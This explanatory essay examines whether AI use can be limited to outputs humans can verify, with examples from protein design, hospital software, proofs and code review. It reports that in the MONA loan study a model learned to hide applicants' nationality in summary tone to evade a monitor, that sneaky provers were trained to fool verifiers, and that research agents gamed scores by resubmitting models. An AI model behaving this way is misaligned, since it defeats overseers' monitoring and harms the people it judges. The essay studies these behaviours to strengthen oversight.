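People can measure the effects of some outputs without understanding how the outputs were designed. In November 2026, OpenAI used its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 to design small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence from laboratory tests of binding to all five.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the detailed results. The model designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. OpenAI's models did much better when they redesigned parts of existing antibodies, with 128 of 182 new sequences binding their targets in one set and 179 of 272 in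 another.

The check was just as useful despite the low success rate in the first experiment, because nobody had to guess which 35 designs would work or follow the model's reasons for proposing them. OpenAI, by contrast, scored protein designs by computer, and its newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%. That score is based on a calculation of whether a design has the intended shape, and the protein might still behave differently in a test tube.

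Laboratory tests also produce false positives. If a test wrongly shows binding for 1% of the proteins that don't bind, it would produce about three false positives among 322 designs, so most of the 35 successes would be real. If only one design in 1,000 really bound, the same test would produce about ten false positives for every real success. Repeating the test would remove random errors, but not false positives that the same protein causes every time.

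Binding is also only a small part of what a patient needs from a drug. A protein that binds to its target might still be toxic, or break down before it reaches the right part of the body. Researchers can test for these problems, but the later experiments take longer.

### What each check leaves to people

These checks differ mainly in how much human judgement is still needed after an output passes. The order below applies to the narrow question each check answers, and it would change for a different purpose. For example, a laboratory test leaves little doubt about whether a protein binds, but a lot of doubt about whether it would make a good medicine.

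| Check | What passing establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement and its definitions say what was meant |
| Laboratory test | The protein showed binding under the test conditions | Whether the test is reliable, and whether binding is enough |
| Software tests | The program gave the expected results in the cases tested | All other cases, the expected results themselves, and the quality of the code |
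| No automatic or experimental check | Nothing | The whole output |

The last row covers a lot of important work, including choosing a research direction, weighing a philosophical argument and deciding whether a plan addresses the right problem. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

Even in mathematics, Lean's kernel can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting or that its proof teaches anyone anything. Safety is even harder to check, because a formal proof that an AI system won't harm people would need a definition of harm precise enough for Lean, and nobody has one that covers everything people mean by the word.

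A program can partly check the output of many tasks. For an answer about the novel, it could confirm that every quotation appears in the book and on the page the answer gives. This would catch invented quotations using little compute and none of the labeller's fifteen minutes, but she would still have to judge whether the quotations support the answer.

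## Restricting AI to tasks whose outputs humans can verify

If nobody can tell whether an answer about the whole novel is right, the company could stop asking for such answers. More generally, people could train and use advanced AI only for work they can check, either themselves or with a tool they have good reason to trust. They would give up some of what the policy can do but know more about the quality of what they got.

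The restriction has to cover training as well as use. If a company sells only checked answers but trains its policy on unchecked ones, it still rewards the mistakes its evaluators miss, and the resulting behavior could carry over to the answers it sells.

### What the rule would allow in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to write its software and help with its paperwork. If the rule allows only outputs that humans can verify, then whether the hospital can use an output depends on what checks are available, not on how hard the output was to produce.

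| Output | Available check | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dose calculator with a formal proof that no dose exceeds the pharmacists' limits | A proof checker, and pharmacists who read the limits | Yes |
| A new screen for booking appointments | An engineer reads the code and staff try it out | Yes |
| A letter to a patient's family doctor | The hospital doctor who treated the patient reads it | Yes, if the doctor has time to read it properly |
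| A ranking of emergency patients by urgency | Nurses' own rankings, and what later happens to the patients | Only in a trial where staff don't act on it, until the results are good enough |
| A rewrite of the whole records system that passes every test | Tests that cover some cases | Not yet: engineers must first review each part, then the whole |
| A ten-year plan for closing wards | Nothing reliable before the decision | No, although the AI system could do calculations for a plan that people write |

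Permission to use the ranking couldn't be permanent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that the relation between inputs and correct answers can change while the inputs look the same. If doctors discover that a common symptom needs urgent treatment, the old ranking becomes wrong even though the same kinds of patients keep arriving. The hospital would have to keep comparing the ranking with what happens to patients.

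### Accepting only proved outputs

In the strictest version of the proposal, computers run only software that another program has checked. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI systems deliver software with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. A drone would need a proof of safety before taking off, and a DNA synthesis machine would need one before making anything.

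As with proofs checked in Lean, nobody would have to trust the author. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker with only 300 lines of code, which people could inspect. They expect that an AI system would deliver most programs as ordinary code, using methods it had discovered, because the workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify.

People would still control the specification, with help from AI. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and proving that it worked. AI agents have since written a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the specification now looks like the harder part. One of the easier specifications Tegmark and Omohundro suggest is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Software could provably meet this specification and still let in someone with a stolen password.

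The difficulty is greater when software affects the physical world. A proof can show that the hospital's calculator never exceeds the pharmacists' limits. Proving that the patient will be safe would require a formal model of the patient's body, and people would have to judge whether that model was accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro think precise models of physical and social systems are possible. Their case is strong for computer security but much weaker for medicine, where the model could easily leave out something that matters.

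### Training models to write solutions that people can follow

A milder version restricts how a model presents its work, so that a weaker checker can follow it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a small model, the verifier, learned to predict which were correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

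The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find mistakes that the verifier would accept.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they had trained a prover only to get the right answer, which made it much more accurate but eventually made its solutions almost unreadable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as before training, but its accuracy rose only half as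 much. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a legibility tax. For example, if training only for correct answers had raised accuracy from 40% to 80%, the helpful prover would have reached 60%.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker checker can follow. This makes sense for mathematics, where a valid written solution shows that the answer is correct however the first model found it. It would be less useful for the hospital's ranking of patients, because a clear explanation could sound right without being the real reason for the ranking.

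Kirchner and colleagues' method also needs known correct answers, since both the prover and the verifier learned from them. Developers would have to test whether the prover also writes more clearly on problems without known answers.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer can foresee

A policy that works in several steps can set up a trick in one step and benefit from it in another. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains each step on the rewards that follow as well as the immediate one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, restrict what the policy learns from. An overseer, who could be a person or a model of human judgement, estimates how useful each step will be without seeing what it leads to. The policy is then trained to raise only

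immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

A step whose benefit the overseer can't foresee earns nothing extra, even if it would lead to a high reward later.

In one experiment, a language model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the rewritten version. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. To get a perfect score, the model had to get information about nationality past the monitor.

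With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. It almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, its score fell sharply. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the model wrote approvingly of a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration.

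If a correct decision earns 1 point, secretly encoding the nationality in the summary raises the expected reward for the decision from about 0.7 to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the summary credit for that gain, but MONA trained the summary only on the monitor's verdict, so encoding the nationality earned no reward even if nobody detected it. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

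The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval. The trained model then learned to signal the nationality to the copy. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible, not whether it turned out well.

MONA doesn't help with a trick that needs only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. A policy can also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. The method divides the overseer's job into smaller steps, but the overseer must still be able to judge each one.

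MONA also rules out some good ideas. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the AI system AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. MONA can still exceed human performance in other ways. If the overseer's approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each step, then a perfectly trained MONA policy does at least as well as that expert. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, since they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

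### Are checkable outputs powerful enough?

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) that no AI output that humans can check could save the world. He expects that within about two years of one group building an AI system able to destroy the world, several other groups will have one too. The first group would therefore have to use its system for a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop all the others. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI.

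In point 30 of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't check such an act in advance. If they already knew how to do it, they wouldn't need the AI system. The plan must therefore rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out everything it would do from their own knowledge. He adds that if people could foresee all the effects of a system's actions, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world.

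Yudkowsky infers too quickly that people can't check a solution they couldn't find themselves. Mathematicians can check the proofs that OpenAI's model found for the ten open problems. An AI system could also teach people a missing fact and let them test it before they rely on it. However, these replies work best for theorems and small experiments. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a single large action, such as a plan to disable the world's chips. The plan would affect companies, armies and governments, and nobody could prove how they would react or safely rehearse it.

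Safety may not depend on one decisive action, though. People could use AI for many smaller tasks, such as making software more secure, improving tests for deception, and developing ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, but people can evaluate them one at a time, and a mistake in one needn't be fatal.

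Yudkowsky answers that a safe, weak system doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one. He accepts that a complete worldwide halt to progress in AI hardware and software would remove the deadline. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments could achieve such a halt, a political question that experiments on AI systems can't settle.

### Research that a benchmark can score

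The best evidence that checkable research can be useful comes from Yueh-Han and colleagues, whose AI agents beat experienced researchers at reducing problems such as deception and sycophancy. People chose ten such problems and several benchmarks for each. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. A separate program scored the results on test questions the agents never saw.

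For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the agents had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

It combined these figures with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, compared with 0.33 under an ordinary average. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmarks.

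The comparison with people favored the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and on average needed 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

Yueh-Han and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised the model's score to 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging evidence for using weaker, better-understood systems to align stronger ones, though it covers only those ten failures.

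Some agents cheated. An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them for resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count doesn't include any cheating the monitor missed.

The study leaves out failures that have no benchmark, including new ones that might appear only in more capable systems, and problems that would emerge only after days of work. It also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive later training. Above all, no benchmark can determine whether fixing these ten failures makes a model safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that both people and AI agents miss, leaving developers wrongly confident in it. Under the restriction, agents could run the scored experiments, but they couldn't supply a safety assessment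 that people had to accept on trust.

### More work than people can review

People who can check a single change to a hospital's software may not be able to check a thousand a day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The developers reached the target after ten months. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, which is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

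But human review didn't keep up. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these percentages and the growth in volume start from the same baseline, then for every 100 changes made earlier, 310 were made later, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99, even though people reviewed more code than before. He and colleagues can't rule out harm to quality, because reversals don't capture every defect or show whether code will be hard to maintain.

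The same pattern appears in software for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally fell as signs of AI automation increased. The typical gap in review between AI-written and other changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users may account for much of it. In a survey of 239 code reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more changes to review after AI-written ones became common.

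An organization that followed the restriction strictly would have to limit its use of AI output to what its reviewers could check. If a hospital's engineers can properly review 40 software changes a day, the hospital can release only 40 of the AI system's changes, even if the system could write 400. Automated checks could raise this limit, but the hospital could rely on them only for the kinds of fault it has shown they reliably catch.

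### Overseers who lose practice

Supervising AI may also make people worse at supervising it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who spend their days approving an AI system's work lose concentration and the skill to do the work themselves. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet still have to take over in the hardest cases.

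Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could affect training. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary without reading the details, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of good work. Training then produces more confident summaries, which make careful reading seem even less necessary. Reviewers would be able to judge fewer outputs reliably, so an output that the rule once allowed might no longer be safe to allow.

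There is still little evidence that using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a certain kind of growth in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. But the study had only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and some other measures didn't decline significantly. The result is a reason to monitor skills, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes them.

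The hospital could have pharmacists calculate some doses without the software each week, and have them record their own answer before they see the AI system's. It could also add known errors to the work they review and move anyone who starts missing them to another task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures like these, along with regular breaks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that junior staff need some of the routine work that companies would most like to automate, because doing it teaches them to judge difficult cases. These measures take time away from reviewing, so they further reduce how much AI work the hospital can accept.

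### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

Reviewers can check every part perfectly and still miss a problem in how the parts work together. Suppose the AI system writes a form that records children's weights in pounds and a dose calculator that expects kilograms. The form stores weights correctly, and the calculator provably never exceeds the limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get at most 200 milligrams, but the calculator treats the weight as 44 kilograms and allows 440 milligrams.

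A person could easily spot this mistake by looking at both parts together. But checking 40 parts this way means checking 780 pairs, and some faults involve three or more parts. Training can also produce faults that appear only when parts are combined. In the loan experiment, each summary passed the monitor, but the summary and the decision together discriminated by nationality.

The rule therefore has to apply to the assembled system as well as to its parts. Formal proofs help if each part's specification includes everything the others rely on, such as units. Engineers can also test the whole system on invented patients before anyone uses it. For a long task with serious consequences, *The Ineliminable Anchor* recommends regular checkpoints and a check before any irreversible action. For example, the hospital could let the AI system prepare a transfer of its patient records, but have staff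 confirm that the new copy is complete before deleting the old one.

### Competitors who skip the checks

Restricting AI to work that humans can verify costs money, and a competitor can avoid the cost by ignoring the restriction. Suppose an AI system writes a software change for $2 and an engineer spends an hour checking it for $100. A company that skips the check saves $100 on every change. If the price of AI then falls to 20 cents, checking accounts for almost the whole cost, and skipping it still saves $100. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the pressure to cut this cost leads companies to release unverified work and let hidden risks build up.

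Hospitals may resist the pressure better than most companies because they can be liable for harm to patients. Customers and regulators could also demand evidence of review. The pressure is harder to resist for two AI developers who each fear the other will build a more capable system first. If one holds back, its own system is safer, but people are still exposed to the other's. Restricting the most dangerous work would therefore probably require an agreement that each side can verify, which is the problem Scher's 28 mechanisms address.

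### How the permitted range changes

Better ways to check AI outputs would let people safely accept more of them. If a new tool could prove that every part of the hospital's records system uses the same units, engineers could stop looking for mismatched units and review larger parts of the system at once. If a trial showed that the AI system's rankings of emergency patients led to fewer deaths than the nurses' rankings, the hospital could start using the AI system's rankings.

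A verifier that works on today's policy may fail on a stronger one. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack their verifiers. After the first round of training, none of the attacks they tried worked on a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some of them until the fourth round. Developers would need to repeat such tests whenever the policy improves, and narrow the range of tasks again if a verifier begins to fail.

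Better checking also leaves people with the work of deciding what they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort on a task that an AI system can't check for itself as roughly

(ν + c) × E,

where E is the size of the task, ν is the share that is new enough to need human decisions, and c is the cost of review relative to the size of the task. If E is 1,000 hours, ν is 0.1 and c is 0.3, people have to work for 400 hours. A tool that cuts c to 0.05 reduces this to 150, but even a perfect one couldn't take it below 100. The plan for closing wards would stay outside the permitted range for a similar reason. Doctors, patients and taxpayers disagree about what a good plan should achieve, and a checking tool can't decide that for them.
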